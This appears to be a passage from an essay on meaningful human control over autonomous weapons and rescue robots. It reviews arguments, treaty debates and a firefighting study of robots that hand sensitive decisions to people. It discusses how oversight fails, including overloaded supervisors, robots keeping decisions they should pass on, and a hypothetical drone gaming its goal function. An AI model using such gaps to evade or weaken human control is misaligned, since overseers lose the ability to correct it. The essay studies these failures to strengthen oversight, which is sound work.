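3. So its decisions are morally deficient in at least one respect, even when no person could have chosen better.

This conclusion is more modest than Asaro's. A decision can be flawed in one respect and still be the best available. If autonomous weapons spared a great many civilians, that could outweigh the flaw. The argument therefore supports a human decision mainly where people decide about as well as the machine would.

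Wood could also reply to the premise about machines, since he thinks they execute processes and decide nothing. If he is right, we should examine the reasons of the people who built the machine and sent it out, and those reasons may be excellent. The racist soldier troubles us because he has bad reasons of his own. A robot that brings out unconscious people first, because a chief who cares about them told it to, has no motive of its own that could replace hers.

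### Judgement

In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, his 2023 evidence to a British parliamentary committee, Enemark considers a machine that can detect an object with the size and shape of a rifle. A soldier would also judge who is carrying the rifle and why, and for Enemark that judgement distinguishes deciding whether to shoot from detecting a rifle. He sees a similar problem in the rule that harm to civilians must be proportionate to the military gain, because there is no common unit for weighing a human life against a military objective.

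Rules can fail in other ways too. In a dilemma, following the rule and breaking it both end badly. Sometimes the rule itself is wrong, and a good soldier disobeys it. Sometimes the rule allows a soldier to kill an enemy and he lets the man live. Enemark thinks that if machines took over these decisions, people would lose the opportunity to show mercy, even if the machines followed the rules better. The argument has one more step than the others:

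1. No set of rules written in advance covers every case in which a good person would depart from the rules.
2. A machine can apply rules, or patterns it has learned, but cannot judge when to depart from them.
3. Nobody can tell beforehand which cases will be the exceptions.
4. So a person has to look at every case.

The second premise is partly a claim about technology, and newer systems have weakened it. Enemark assumed narrow systems that each perform one function, and set general ones aside as highly speculative. General-purpose models can now describe what the people in a picture seem to be doing, which is a good part of working out who is carrying the rifle and why. Better technology would not refute the version given by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who hold that moral judgement requires capacities such as moral imagination or moral experience, which no robot can have even in principle.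 But they also allow, for the sake of argument, that a robot without these capacities might make the same decisions as a person or better ones, and in that case the exceptions would no longer need a person to judge them.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. If a machine could at least recognise that a case was unusual, a person would need to see only the unusual cases, which is the view of those who want machines to hand over sensitive decisions. Letting people depart from a rule also makes it possible for them to act on prejudice, which was a large part of the worry about disabled patients in German triage.

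### Three roles for the person

These arguments give the person different jobs. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini combine three of them in one account of weapons. The person must be a *fail-safe*, who prevents unlawful attacks when the machine goes wrong. She must secure *accountability*, so that harm does not fall into a responsibility gap. She must also supply *moral agency*, so that a moral agent, never an artificial one, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

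Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to choose every target by default, but they accept exceptions if states agree on them internationally. Their scale has five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Who does what | Where they accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Default |
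| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Targets that planners have already identified; orderly surroundings where a person confirms that there are no civilians |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks while a person can override it | Defence of occupied sites and vehicles |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks on goals set beforehand | Nowhere |

The Israeli Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, shows why a single level of human control would not suit every weapon. The system does not select people to kill, and people on the ground may die if an operator takes too long to approve each interception. A supervisor who can stop it still acts as a fail-safe and is still answerable for it. Such supervision is not enough for a machine that searches a town for enemy fighters, because civilians may walk into view and any mistake could kill one of them. Amoroso and Tamburrini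 also want closer control over weapons that learn, operate in swarms or circle for a long time in search of a target, since these are harder to predict.

A weapon aimed at objects can still harm people. Enemark describes the Harpy, an Israeli munition that flies over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then crashes into it. It stays within set limits of time and place, but it apparently has no way to call off the attack if people come near the radar. He too would vary the level of control. Under what he calls a *green-light* arrangement, the weapon waits until an operator decides to go ahead, while under a *red-light* arrangement it can proceed within a set time unless an operator stops it. He would allow the red-light kind more readily at sea, where there are few bystanders, than in a city, and he thinks police should face stricter limits than soldiers.

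Several of the writers who make the best arguments for human decision do not demand it every time, but they do insist on it when the machine would otherwise choose which people to kill.

### From killing to rescue

A weapon can't kill anyone while it waits for human approval, but a rescue robot that waits leaves people in the smoke. Suppose the chief's robot takes three minutes to bring out each victim and the stairs will hold for ten minutes. If it doesn't have to wait for her, it can bring out three people in nine minutes. If she studies a picture for thirty seconds before each rescue, the third would take until ten and a half minutes, after the stairs had collapsed. She can save some of that time by choosing the next victim while the robot is still carrying the last one, but only if the robot has already found that person.

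This reverses which arrangement is the cautious one. In war, requiring a green light makes the default to refrain from a grave act. In a burning building, it makes the default to leave everyone where they are, so a red light, which lets the robot start unless the chief objects, will often be safer. As with Iron Dome, people die when action is delayed. Unlike a rocket interceptor, though, the robot may have to rank one person above another, and the moral-agency role is supposed to keep machines from doing that.

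The dignity argument loses some of its force here, because a victim whom the robot passes over dies from the fire and not from an attack. Many people also consider a lottery a fair way to share out scarce treatment. Nobody who draws lots weighs what each person stands to lose, but the losers cannot easily complain of disrespect. If a lottery may decide who gets help, it can't be true that someone must always weigh each life first. A defender of the dignity argument could answer that the people who chose the lottery did so out of respect for everyone in it. That is a good answer, but a fire service could give the same one for a robot whose ranking rule it had chosen with care.

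Part of the argument still holds. The dead man's family may want to talk to someone who knew he was there and chose, with regret, to go to someone else first. A printout of the ranking would give them much less. But the residents could reasonably decide that this isn't worth a slower rescue and prefer the faster robot.

The right-reasons argument seems even weaker. Sprinklers save people without acting for any reason, and nobody thinks that makes the rescue worse. Killing needs a justification that saving doesn't. Choosing to save one person before another does need a justification, and a ranking made without concern for them is perhaps deficient. But that defect has to be weighed against the third victim on the stairs.

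Judgement carries over best to rescue work. The seventy-year-old man who is closest to death may call out that the children should go first. The chief can hear him, decide whether he means it and do as he asks, while a robot that ranks people by breathing and movement does not take his wishes into account. Mercy works differently in a rescue. A soldier who spares an enemy usually gives up a military advantage, but a chief who departs from the triage rule out of pity for one victim takes away another victim's turn to be rescued, and that person may never learn why.

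### Overload and delay

A person who has to make every decision may not have time to make any of them properly. Suppose one supervisor watches six search drones, and each presents her with a choice between victims every two minutes. She has twenty seconds for each choice. If she needs a minute, she will soon be approving the system's proposals without thinking them through, and the machine will in effect be choosing between the victims even though she approves every decision. Enemark describes how people in fast and confusing situations come to trust a machine because they feel they have no alternative, and he calls such trust "forced and therefore false".

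Defenders can reply that somebody decided to give her six drones. Three supervisors would have a minute for each choice, and a fire service that employs only one to save money cannot fairly cite her overload as a reason to delegate. Enemark also suggests limiting how fast a machine processes information so that people can keep up. He distrusts designs that let an operator pass a critical decision to the machine by flicking a switch, because she will be tempted to do so under pressure. He also objects that advocates of autonomous weapons compare them with the poor record of human soldiers without also considering how much people could improve. By the same reasoning, a rescue robot should be compared with a crew that has enough trained supervisors.

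The demand for more staff is fair in rescue as well as in war, but meeting it does not remove the problem. Deciding whom to help first means comparing victims. If three supervisors each see the pictures from only two of six drones, none of them can rank everyone the drones have found. Someone has to combine the pictures, and that person then faces the same time pressure.

Slowing the machines down is much harder to defend. In war, a slower weapon can benefit people it might have hit by mistake, but in a fire the delay harms the victims. A service could instead keep its extra drones on the ground until it had trained people to supervise them, but the crew might then miss someone those drones would have found. A defender of the strict view may accept these harms, but she then has to say how many lives a human decision is worth, and the three arguments do not provide a number.

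### Who asks for a human decision in 2026

In public debate, the view is strongest where machines would select people to attack. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes an August joint statement by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross committee, Mirjana Spoljaric. They called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line and urged states to negotiate binding rules. Their red line does not cover a machine that shoots down missiles, let alone one that ranks the injured.

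States can support a treaty without supporting a requirement that a person choose each target. More than 70 states accepted the experts' draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But the draft left open whether a person must choose each target. A requirement for human review of targets selected by AI would have come closer to the strict view, but American and Russian diplomats reportedly had it removed, according to IBTimes UK's *US and Russia Quietly Strip Ethics and Human Review Safeguards* (2026). Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) relays an account from anonymous sources that, in the last fifteen hours of the September talks, the same diplomats also deleted a demand for "predictable and reliable" operation. The United States largely prefers to let each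 state impose its own controls in line with the laws of war, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Guardian reporting, *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026).

The review conference in November then weakened the plan for a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account sympathetic to the treaty's supporters, reports that a clear majority began the week in favour of negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", even in a version that left open whether the result would be binding. By the last morning, the text had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. States are now to elaborate an instrument by consensus, but its content and legal status are unsettled, so the mandate does not commit any state to requiring human decisions.

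*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of an understanding between the American and Chinese presidents. Bessent told CNBC that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. In the same interview, he spoke more narrowly of "major military actions", and of no major operation starting without a human being involved. The narrower version requires very little, because a general who orders an offensive would satisfy it even if machines then picked every target for a month.

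Pope Leo XIV extends the case furthest beyond weapons. In his address of 30 October, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Leo XIV (2026) says that certain decisions must never be delegated. His examples are lists of suspects and border-control databases, which risk reducing a person to a piece of data. He also recalls Pope Francis's narrower point that nobody should entrust a machine with the choice to take a human life. He then requires that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force always remain subject to effective, informed and responsible human *controllo*, which Silverman renders in English as "oversight". He does not mention triage, but deciding which of two people to pull from a fire is a decision about human life, and the address supports two readings of what a fire chief would have to do. "Never delegated" would oblige her to choose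 for herself, while "oversight" would let her watch the robot choose and keep a hand on the stop button.

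## The case for control by instructions given in advance

Every reading of the Pope's address has the fire chief present while the robot chooses, but on the second of the four views she doesn't have to be. She can settle the choice before the robot goes in by giving it goals, limits and an order of priority, and she keeps moral control if she does this carefully and answers for the results. Wood gives the fullest defence of this view, and he means his argument to cover autonomous machines in general, not only weapons.

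### Bans in disguise

Article 36 and Human Rights Watch have asked for human control over "individual attacks". Wood objects that a weapon that finds its own targets out of contact could never meet this condition, so the proposed rule for using such weapons amounts to a disguised ban. This is a little unfair to Human Rights Watch, which wrote in 2016 that only a ban could guarantee meaningful control. Wood's argument that the condition rules out too much is stronger. Anti-missile systems often fire with nobody in or on the loop, and few people object to them. A shell that scatters small bombs over a field would also fail the condition if each bomb counts as an attack, because the gunner cannot foresee what each one will hit. That example may not help him, since many states have banned such shells for roughly this reason.

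If people don't have to control each attack, they have to exercise control somewhere else. Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "firing loop", in which a weapon carries out its rules, and the "policy loop", in which people set them. He thinks people need to be in the policy loop, where they can limit a weapon in several ways. Some limits are physical, such as a five-mile range that keeps a weapon from hitting a city fifty miles away. People can also limit where, when and what a weapon attacks. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon whose sensors can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. A careful commander would keep it away from farmland, or send it at night, when no one is farming but the tanks are still in the field. She could also give it a list of markings that identify things it must never attack, or require several sensors to agree.

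Each limit removes some possible outcomes, and anything the weapon then hits is the result of a person's decisions about where, when and what to attack. If it destroys a bulldozer despite the limits, Wood thinks the commander still had control, because people can control what they set in motion without ever fully controlling how it turns out. She knew the risk and took it, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a house from which enemies are firing.

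These methods work less well in rescue. A commander can pick a battlefield without bulldozers, but a fire service has to send its robot wherever the victims are and cannot wait for a quiet night. Physical limits still help, since a drone that can only deliver supplies will seldom injure anyone. But they don't determine who gets the supplies first, so most of the chief's control has to come from the priority order, which is the hardest part of the instructions to write.

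### The thermostat

Wood uses a thermostat to argue against the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. He sets the one in his office to 72 degrees Fahrenheit. A colleague coming to a meeting there has a medical condition and may fall ill if the room is cold. This gives Wood a moral reason to turn up the heat, but the thermostat cannot detect that reason.

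Wood also imagines a smarter thermostat, to answer the objection that an ordinary one is merely automatic. This one learns how warm he feels and keeps the room at what feels like 72 degrees to him. On the day of the meeting he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, which is bad for his colleague. Wood supposes that he can change the setting only early in the morning, so he is off the loop by the time the colleague arrives. He insists that the thermostat was still under his control all along, and that he is at fault for forgetting about his colleague.

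The example shows that a person can be answerable for a device that responds to none of his moral reasons. But moral control also requires people to determine how the decision comes out, and the example is less convincing on that point. Wood never decided that his own comfort mattered more than his colleague's health, because he didn't think about it. The room got colder by default. If he had thought about it and left the setting alone, he would have made the decision. Likewise, when a chief gives a robot a careless order, nobody has weighed one victim's claim against another's. The chief controls the choice in advance only if she has considered it.

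### Extending and offloading the will

Wood calls a machine *will-extending* if it carries out what a person has already decided, such as destroying every armoured vehicle in a certain grid square. A machine is *will-offloading* if it leads people to replace their own judgement with its output. His main example is software that recommends targets. The person sees the recommendation first, and it influences everything she thinks afterwards. If she trusts the software more than herself, she ends up just carrying out its recommendations. A weapon that nobody can recall may therefore be under better human control than a program that only gives advice.

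This is awkward for the strict view, which lets machines advise as long as a person decides. The distinction between advising and deciding depends at least as much on what people do as on the kind of machine they use. Wood accepts that good design and training can keep advisory software from replacing judgement. By the same logic, a chief who signs a manufacturer's standard instructions without working out who gets the lowest priority under them has offloaded the decision before the alarm rings.

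Wood calls his account of the distinction a first look, and he does not present it as a case for using autonomous weapons. He also rules out machines that keep learning in the field.

### Directives for machines

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) borrows a medical model for giving well-considered instructions, the advance care directive. These directives emerged in the 1970s so that patients could refuse treatments such as tube feeding near the end of life, when they might no longer be able to speak for themselves. Devitt proposes an *advance control directive* for machines that will act out of contact, too fast for people to follow, or too slowly for anyone to keep paying attention.

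Most of the work happens during planning. A commander goes through the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones until she can follow each decision. She then signs a directive that describes the machine and its weak points, the missions and conditions the machine is meant for, her goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which functions, and what records the machine must keep. The directive also has to cover failures to act. For example, Devitt asks what an autonomous vessel should do near a stranded boat full of citizens if helping them would reveal its position.

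Devitt acknowledges that the medical model has a poor record. Directives have helped some people, such as dementia patients and elderly people in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic, but a lot of evidence shows that they make little difference to the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly, and conversations beforehand rarely go deep enough to cover what happens. Devitt hopes for better results with machines, because people can restrict them to a few well-planned functions and the machines will not go back on what was agreed. But the hard part in hospitals is foreseeing the situation, and that is no easier when a machine carries out the instructions.

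A fire chief's directive also differs from a patient's because it would rank other people, none of whom signed it. The patient's has authority because it concerns her own body, so the fire chief's has to get its authority from another source, such as a public body that answers to the residents.

### Goal functions

*Telling autonomous systems what to do* (Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx, 2018) proposes that people write the directive as a *goal function*, which gives a value to every possible outcome, and let the machine work out how to reach the best one. The paper considers it unfeasible to list what the machine should do in every situation, because there are far too many combinations of situations and actions. *Governing ethical and effective behaviour intelligent systems* (Elands, Huizing and colleagues) gives the example of a self-driving car that finds its route by weighing travel time,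 comfort, environmental impact and road safety, with weights that people choose.

Elands and colleagues, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, also propose who should choose the weights in a military system. Parliament would set the ethical part of the function, the government and military authorities would add strategic goals and constraints, and the commander would fit the mission's goals within these. The machine could never change the function. Outsiders can inspect the ethical part, but nobody can inspect a commander's intuition. Some rules can also be red lines that apply whatever the weights, even if the results are then slightly worse.

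The commander sees the machine's plan before it starts and can veto it. But anyone who intervenes against the plan may have to justify doing so to the judicial authorities, which gives the commander a reason not to intervene even when the plan is bad.

Other moral choices remain after the weights are chosen. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) contrasts functions that add up everyone's welfare with functions that count only the welfare of the worst-off person, and warns that such functions can leave out moral considerations other than consequences. When outcomes are uncertain, a planner can judge an action by its average result or by its worst one, and an engineer could easily pick either without noticing that the choice was a moral one.

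A machine can satisfy a goal in a way that nobody wanted. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) calls this perverse instantiation and treats it as a serious constraint on the design of goal functions. A drone that earns a point for every critically injured person it reaches could raise its score by leaving lightly injured people until their injuries became critical.

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, trace part of the problem to functions of the form U(s′), which depend only on the resulting state, s′. They propose Uₓ(s, a, s′), the value a person x places on the whole step from a state s, through an action a, to the new state s′. This function can assign different values to reaching someone who was critical from the start and reaching someone who became critical while the drone waited, even if both patients end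 up in the same condition. Asking people to value every possible step would take far too long, so Aliman and Kester settle for approximations that society revises at regular intervals, much as it holds elections.

### One instruction in a mine

Devitt's less controversial examples include rules for robots that go into tunnels to find and help trapped miners. Suppose a drone carrying packs of breathable air into a smoky mine loses radio contact at a junction. Tags on the miners' helmets transmit where each miner is and how badly they are hurt. The chief has given the drone one instruction: *critically injured first, unless two others can be reached sooner*. The times below are flying times from the junction. The miners are all in separate tunnels, except for the two others in case 1, who are in the same tunnel.

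| Case | Critically injured | Others | Whom the drone should help first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, at 6 minutes | Two in the same tunnel, at 2 and 3 minutes | The two others |
| 2 | One, at 6 minutes | Two, at 2 and 9 minutes | The critically injured miner |
| 3 | One, at 6 minutes | Two, at 4 minutes each | Unclear |
| 4 | Two, at 5 minutes each | None | No answer |

Case 4 is a tie, which the chief could have settled by adding a coin toss to the instructions. Case 3 is harder. The drone could reach either of the other two miners before the critically injured one, but not both. It would need four minutes to reach one, four to return to the junction and four to reach the other, twelve in all. The exception applies if "can be reached sooner" refers to each of them separately, but not if it refers to both together.

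A goal function would settle the case. Suppose the drone minimises the total time the miners wait, and each minute counts *k* times as much for the critically injured miner as for the others. If the drone goes to him first, he waits 6 minutes and the others wait 16 and 24, for a total of 6*k* + 40. If it goes to him last, the others wait 4 and 12 minutes and he waits 22, for a total of 22*k* + 16. The totals are equal when *k* is 1.5. Above that he comes first, and below it he comes last. (Going to him second always scores halfway between the two.)

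The chief's sentence suggests that a critically injured miner counts for more than one other person but less than two, so *k* should be between 1 and 2. Both answers, 1.8 and 1.2, are in that range. He waits six minutes at 1.8 and twenty-two at 1.2, yet she could sincerely have given the same instruction in either case.

The formula can also conflict with her instruction. In case 2, any *k* below 3 sends the drone first to the miner two minutes away, which the instruction forbids. If the engineers had told the drone to minimize the longest wait, it would go to the critically injured miner last in case 3, because he would then wait 22 minutes, while going to him first would leave someone else waiting 24. Simulations like those Devitt recommends could reveal these conflicts before the drone leaves, but the chief would still have to decide which order of visits she wanted.

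### When the instructions run out

Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, accept control through advance instructions only if the person giving them correctly anticipates the morally important features of the situations the machine will meet. They imagine a drone that photographs a village from low altitude, on a route a person planned to avoid sacred buildings. If a funeral procession crosses the route, human control may be lost, whether or not the planner is to blame, because the drone flies low over the funeral without anyone having decided that it should.

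One remedy is to shorten the period a person has to foresee. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that the Harpy, a radar-hunting munition, searches for only two hours. They also discuss giving a machine goals when its surroundings are too unpredictable for precise orders, but the person then has to understand how the machine turns goals into actions. Even good planners can fail to foresee events. Devitt recalls the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

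Another remedy is to include orders for what the robot should do when something unforeseen happens, so that the chief doesn't have to foresee every event. Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, divide a naval robot's mission into phases that each end in success, failure or exception, and orders specify what comes next in each case. An exception might occur when continuing would violate an ethical constraint. Because the number of paths is finite, people can check all of them beforehand. When something unforeseen happens, a naval robot's orders can be to hold position and await further instructions. A drone that did this at the junction would leave all three miners without air, so a rescue service needs a more active fallback, such as going to the nearest person.

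Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks a machine should leave some comparisons between outcomes undecided. Philosophers have proved that certain plausible principles about the welfare of populations cannot all hold, because together they rank outcomes in a circle, with each better than the one before and the first better than the last. A function that ranks every outcome therefore has to violate at least one of the principles. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in such a circle must be left undecided, because if only one were, the others would form a chain that settled it.

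These theorems compare populations that differ in size and happiness, so they don't apply directly to a choice among three miners. The practical suggestion is still useful, because a drone that recognises a comparison as undecided could ask a person, choose at random or look for a better option. Underground, it can't ask. Aliman and Kester (2022), in *Moral programming*, would leave any random choice in serious cases to people, partly because a person who hesitates may think of something new. In case 3, the chief might think of asking one of the less injured miners to carry a pack to the other while the drone flew to the third. Her advance instructions can authorise a lottery, but they can't include an option she hasn't thought of yet.

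Aliman and Kester held that the AI of 2022 could not create new workarounds of this kind. Current systems can often suggest them, which makes gaps in the instructions less dangerous. But the more a machine improvises, the less the chief can foresee what it will do, and Wood's account of control requires the chief to foresee this roughly.

People's stated priorities can also differ from what they would choose in the moment. Patients change their minds as an illness develops, and researchers who studied triage had trouble collecting people's values by questionnaire. Elands and colleagues would reply that the choice in the moment is not always better, because time pressure and confusion lead commanders into error. Which judgement is better depends on why they differ. The chief's later judgement is better if she has changed her mind after learning that the air in one tunnel is still good, but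 her earlier one may be better if she has changed it because one miner is screaming. A drone out of contact follows the earlier judgement in both cases, and revising the instructions afterwards helps only the next group of miners.

### Out of reach under water

Radio waves barely travel through seawater, cables limit a vehicle's range, and sound carries messages only after a long delay, so nobody can supervise the vehicle's decisions in some underwater missions. Albrecht, Braun and colleagues argue in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* that advance instructions are no substitute for supervision, because a person who decides only when and how to use a vehicle has no meaningful control over its later decisions. They conclude that people should not use highly autonomous vehicles where someone must be responsible, as may be the case with weapons. They would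 accept other safeguards where less is at stake and tests have shown a vehicle to be safe.

Brutzman and colleagues, whose work the arms manufacturer Raytheon funded, draw the opposite conclusion, that well-defined and tested orders can preserve human control across long distances and during long periods without contact. Their lifesaving examples are a robot that helps recover a sailor who fell overboard and one that stays with a drifting lifeboat. Neither robot has to choose between people, so these examples show that advance orders can govern a task, which is easier than settling a moral choice. In their hardest scenario, where an enemy makes a hospital ship look like a warship, they still want a person to confirm the target and authorise lethal force.

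Albrecht and colleagues assume that only someone close to each decision can be responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires less, and a commander who had prepared a directive as thoroughly as Devitt wants could meet it. But the impossibility of live control doesn't show that advance control is good enough, because people can also choose not to send the machine. Which choice is better depends on what happens if the machine stays behind.

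A weapon left in port harms no civilians, but people in the water may drown if a rescue vehicle stays there. An aircrew that drops them a life raft cannot choose who climbs in first, and nobody thinks the crew should keep the raft for that reason. The case for refusing to send the machine is stronger when human rescuers could arrive in time or the service could restore contact, for instance by having the mine drone drop radio relays behind it as it flies. If neither is possible, the service should send the machine with the best instructions it can write, including one for cases it has not foreseen.

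## The case for machines that hand over morally sensitive decisions

A robot that is still in radio contact does not need an instruction for every case, because it can refer decisions to the chief as they arise. The third of the four views therefore favours dynamic task allocation, in which the machine keeps the routine decisions and hands over the morally sensitive ones. The chief makes fewer decisions than on the strict view, and she makes the sensitive ones knowing what has happened inside the building, which she cannot know when she writes her instructions at the door.

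*Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) treats a moral decision as several jobs that different team members can do. One is *moral supervision*, which means recognising a situation, identifying what is morally at stake, and judging whether that matters enough to call for a more careful decision. Under dynamic task allocation, the machine does this supervision and leaves the moral decision to a person.

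In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) write that a robot that hands over morally sensitive decisions has to be good enough at recognising sensitive situations, and that its explanations have to make the person aware of what is at stake without steering her towards one answer. They also caution that reading the explanations takes time, and that a person with too much or too little to do may not notice that the robot has kept a moral decision it should have passed on.

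### A score for moral sensitivity

The same researchers then built two simulated robots that work this way. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, worked with the Rotterdam Fire Brigade, which already sends a remote-controlled robot into buildings that are too dangerous for its crews. Their method has four steps:

1. Expert firefighters named the features that matter most in four decisions: whether to keep searching for victims or concentrate on the fire, whether to extinguish or evacuate first, whether to send firefighters in to find the source of the fire, and whether to send them in to rescue someone.
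2. In a survey, 54 people rated descriptions of these decisions from 0 (not morally sensitive) to 6 (extremely morally sensitive). They also described what would have changed their ratings and how comfortable they would feel if the robot decided.
3. For each decision, the researchers fitted a linear regression, a formula that predicts the rating from the features.
4. During a fire, the robot calculates the score. If it is above a set threshold, the robot gives the decision to the person, and otherwise it decides by itself.

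For sending firefighters in to rescue a victim, the formula is:

*M* = 6.47 − 0.050*R* − 1.91*T* − 0.48*D*

*M* is the predicted moral sensitivity and *R* is the number of minutes until the building collapses. *T* is 1 if the temperature is below the safety limit and 0 if above. *D* is 1 if the victim is near the source of the fire and 0 if far from it. Every twenty minutes that pass add one point.

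| Situation | 60 minutes left | 40 minutes left | 20 minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat above the limit, victim far from the fire | 3.47 | 4.47 | 5.47 |
| Heat above the limit, victim near the fire | 2.99 | 3.99 | 4.99 |
| Heat below the limit, victim far from the fire | 1.56 | 2.56 | 3.56 |

To find a threshold, Verhagen and colleagues compared the sensitivity ratings with people's comfort ratings, which ran from −3 to +3. Average comfort turned negative at a sensitivity of 4.2. They then made one robot with a threshold of 3.5 and a more autonomous one with a threshold of 5.0.

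In the top row of the table, both robots decide for themselves with 60 minutes left before collapse. The less autonomous robot starts handing the decision over at about 59 minutes and the more autonomous one at about 29, so only the first hands it over with 40 minutes left, and both do with 20. If the heat is below the limit, the score can never exceed 4.56, so the more autonomous robot never hands the decision over. In the middle row, with 20 minutes left, it keeps the decision by a hundredth of a point.

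A victim near the fire lowers the moral sensitivity score, perhaps because people thought the right answer was more obvious there. In the formula for continuing the search, one known victim adds 4.63 points and several add 4.65, so having more than one hardly changes the score. This fits Taurek's view that numbers alone should not decide whom to save, although the score measures how sensitive a choice is, not which option is right. In the formula for extinguishing or evacuating first, each victim adds 0.31. When smoke is spreading fast and its source is unknown, three victims give a score of 4.86 and the more autonomous robot decides alone, but with a fourth victim it would call for help.

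The effect of time, 0.050 per minute, also has weaker support than its three decimal places suggest. Both versions of the rescue case in the published survey set the time to collapse at 30 minutes. The figure apparently comes from people's answers about what would have changed their ratings, rather than from ratings of cases with different times.

### Two robots and 72 people

Verhagen and colleagues recruited 72 people from their university and personal contacts. Each participant supervised both robots, in two simulated fires of up to fifteen minutes. The buildings had fourteen offices and would collapse after 150 simulated minutes, each lasting six seconds. The robots followed the same firefighting guidelines and differed only in their thresholds. When one of the four decisions came up, the robot announced who would make it, and the participant could take it over or give it back to the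 robot.

The three groups of participants received different explanations. Everyone saw the situation, the two options, the predicted sensitivity and who would decide. One group saw nothing more. The second also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the sensitivity score. The third also saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option, which the researchers had written beforehand.

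The researchers measured meaningful human control through five components:

| Component | Measure |
|---|---|
| Experienced control | Survey about overview, time pressure and comfort with decisions |
| Involvement | Quiz about the fire, during two pauses |
| Understanding of the robot | Quiz about what the robot had done and how it would act |
| Interaction | How often the participant was right to take over or leave a decision alone |
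| Sense of responsibility | Survey about moral responsibility for bad outcomes |

The final score was the lowest of the component scores, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with 0.9 on four components and 0.4 on understanding the robot would get 0.4. This makes some sense, because a supervisor who knows everything about the fire but never steps in when she should is not in control.

The scoring method comes from research on automated cars. In the 2024 study, Verhagen and colleagues discussed it with a focus group of five experts on human control. Most found it valuable, but they wanted to see every component, because a single number doesn't show what went wrong. An overloaded operator who fails on one component may be easier to help than an inexperienced one who scores higher overall but is weak on three.

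| Result | Less autonomous robot | More autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions given to the person | 71% | 19% |
| Moral trust, 0 to 7 | 5.81 | 5.44 |
| Trust in competence, 0 to 7 | 5.92 | 5.65 |
| Control score | 51% | 47% |

Participants had more moral trust in the less autonomous robot, meaning they thought it more ethical and sincere. They also agreed more with its choices about who should decide, overrode it less often, and had slightly more control over it. The difference in trust in the robots' competence was small enough to be due to chance.

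The explanations had a narrower effect. People who saw the possible consequences took decisions away from the robots more often than either of the other groups. With the more autonomous robot, the difference grew once sensitivity passed 4.1, so they were stepping in where more was at stake. One participant's reason was that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". But the overall association between explanation and behaviour was weak, at 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1.

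No kind of explanation changed either form of trust, people's stated agreement with the robots, the control score or the share of victims rescued. Verhagen and colleagues still recommend explaining consequences, because it led people to take responsibility. They suspect that the task became more demanding when people stepped in more often, which would help explain why the control score did not rise.

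### Would the person step in?

The power to override is supposed to protect people when the robot keeps a decision it should have passed on. Verhagen and colleagues had proposed measuring this with a hit rate, the share of these sensitive decisions that the person takes over (*hits*) rather than leaves with the robot (*misses*). If 4.2 is the right threshold, the more autonomous robot wrongly kept every decision between 4.2 and 5.0. Participants took over only 27 per cent of these on average.

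Only 53 per cent of participants noticed a difference between the two robots, although one left 71 per cent of the decisions to people and the other left 19 per cent. Of the 38 people who noticed, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the other and 5 had no preference. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement. The figures for moral trust and overriding support this conclusion, but fewer than a third of all participants said they preferred the less autonomous robot.

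Longer experience would probably help, since these people had only about 15 minutes with each robot. But a chief who does not know which decisions her robot is making can hardly make good use of her right to overrule it.

The scoring method favoured the less autonomous robot, so the difference in control scores is less informative than it looks. By the researchers' definition, a participant who never intervened with that robot made no interaction mistakes, because it handed over every decision above 3.5. A participant who never intervened with the more autonomous robot made a mistake every time a decision fell between 4.2 and 5.0. Interaction was the lowest-scoring component in 19 per cent of cases with the more autonomous robot and in 1 per cent with the other.

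Understanding of the robot was the component that most often set the final score, in 39 per cent of cases. Some of the questions on this component tested whether people knew when the robot would hand over a decision, which clearly matters. Others asked in which office the robot had found a mildly injured man, a detail that a good supervisor could forget.

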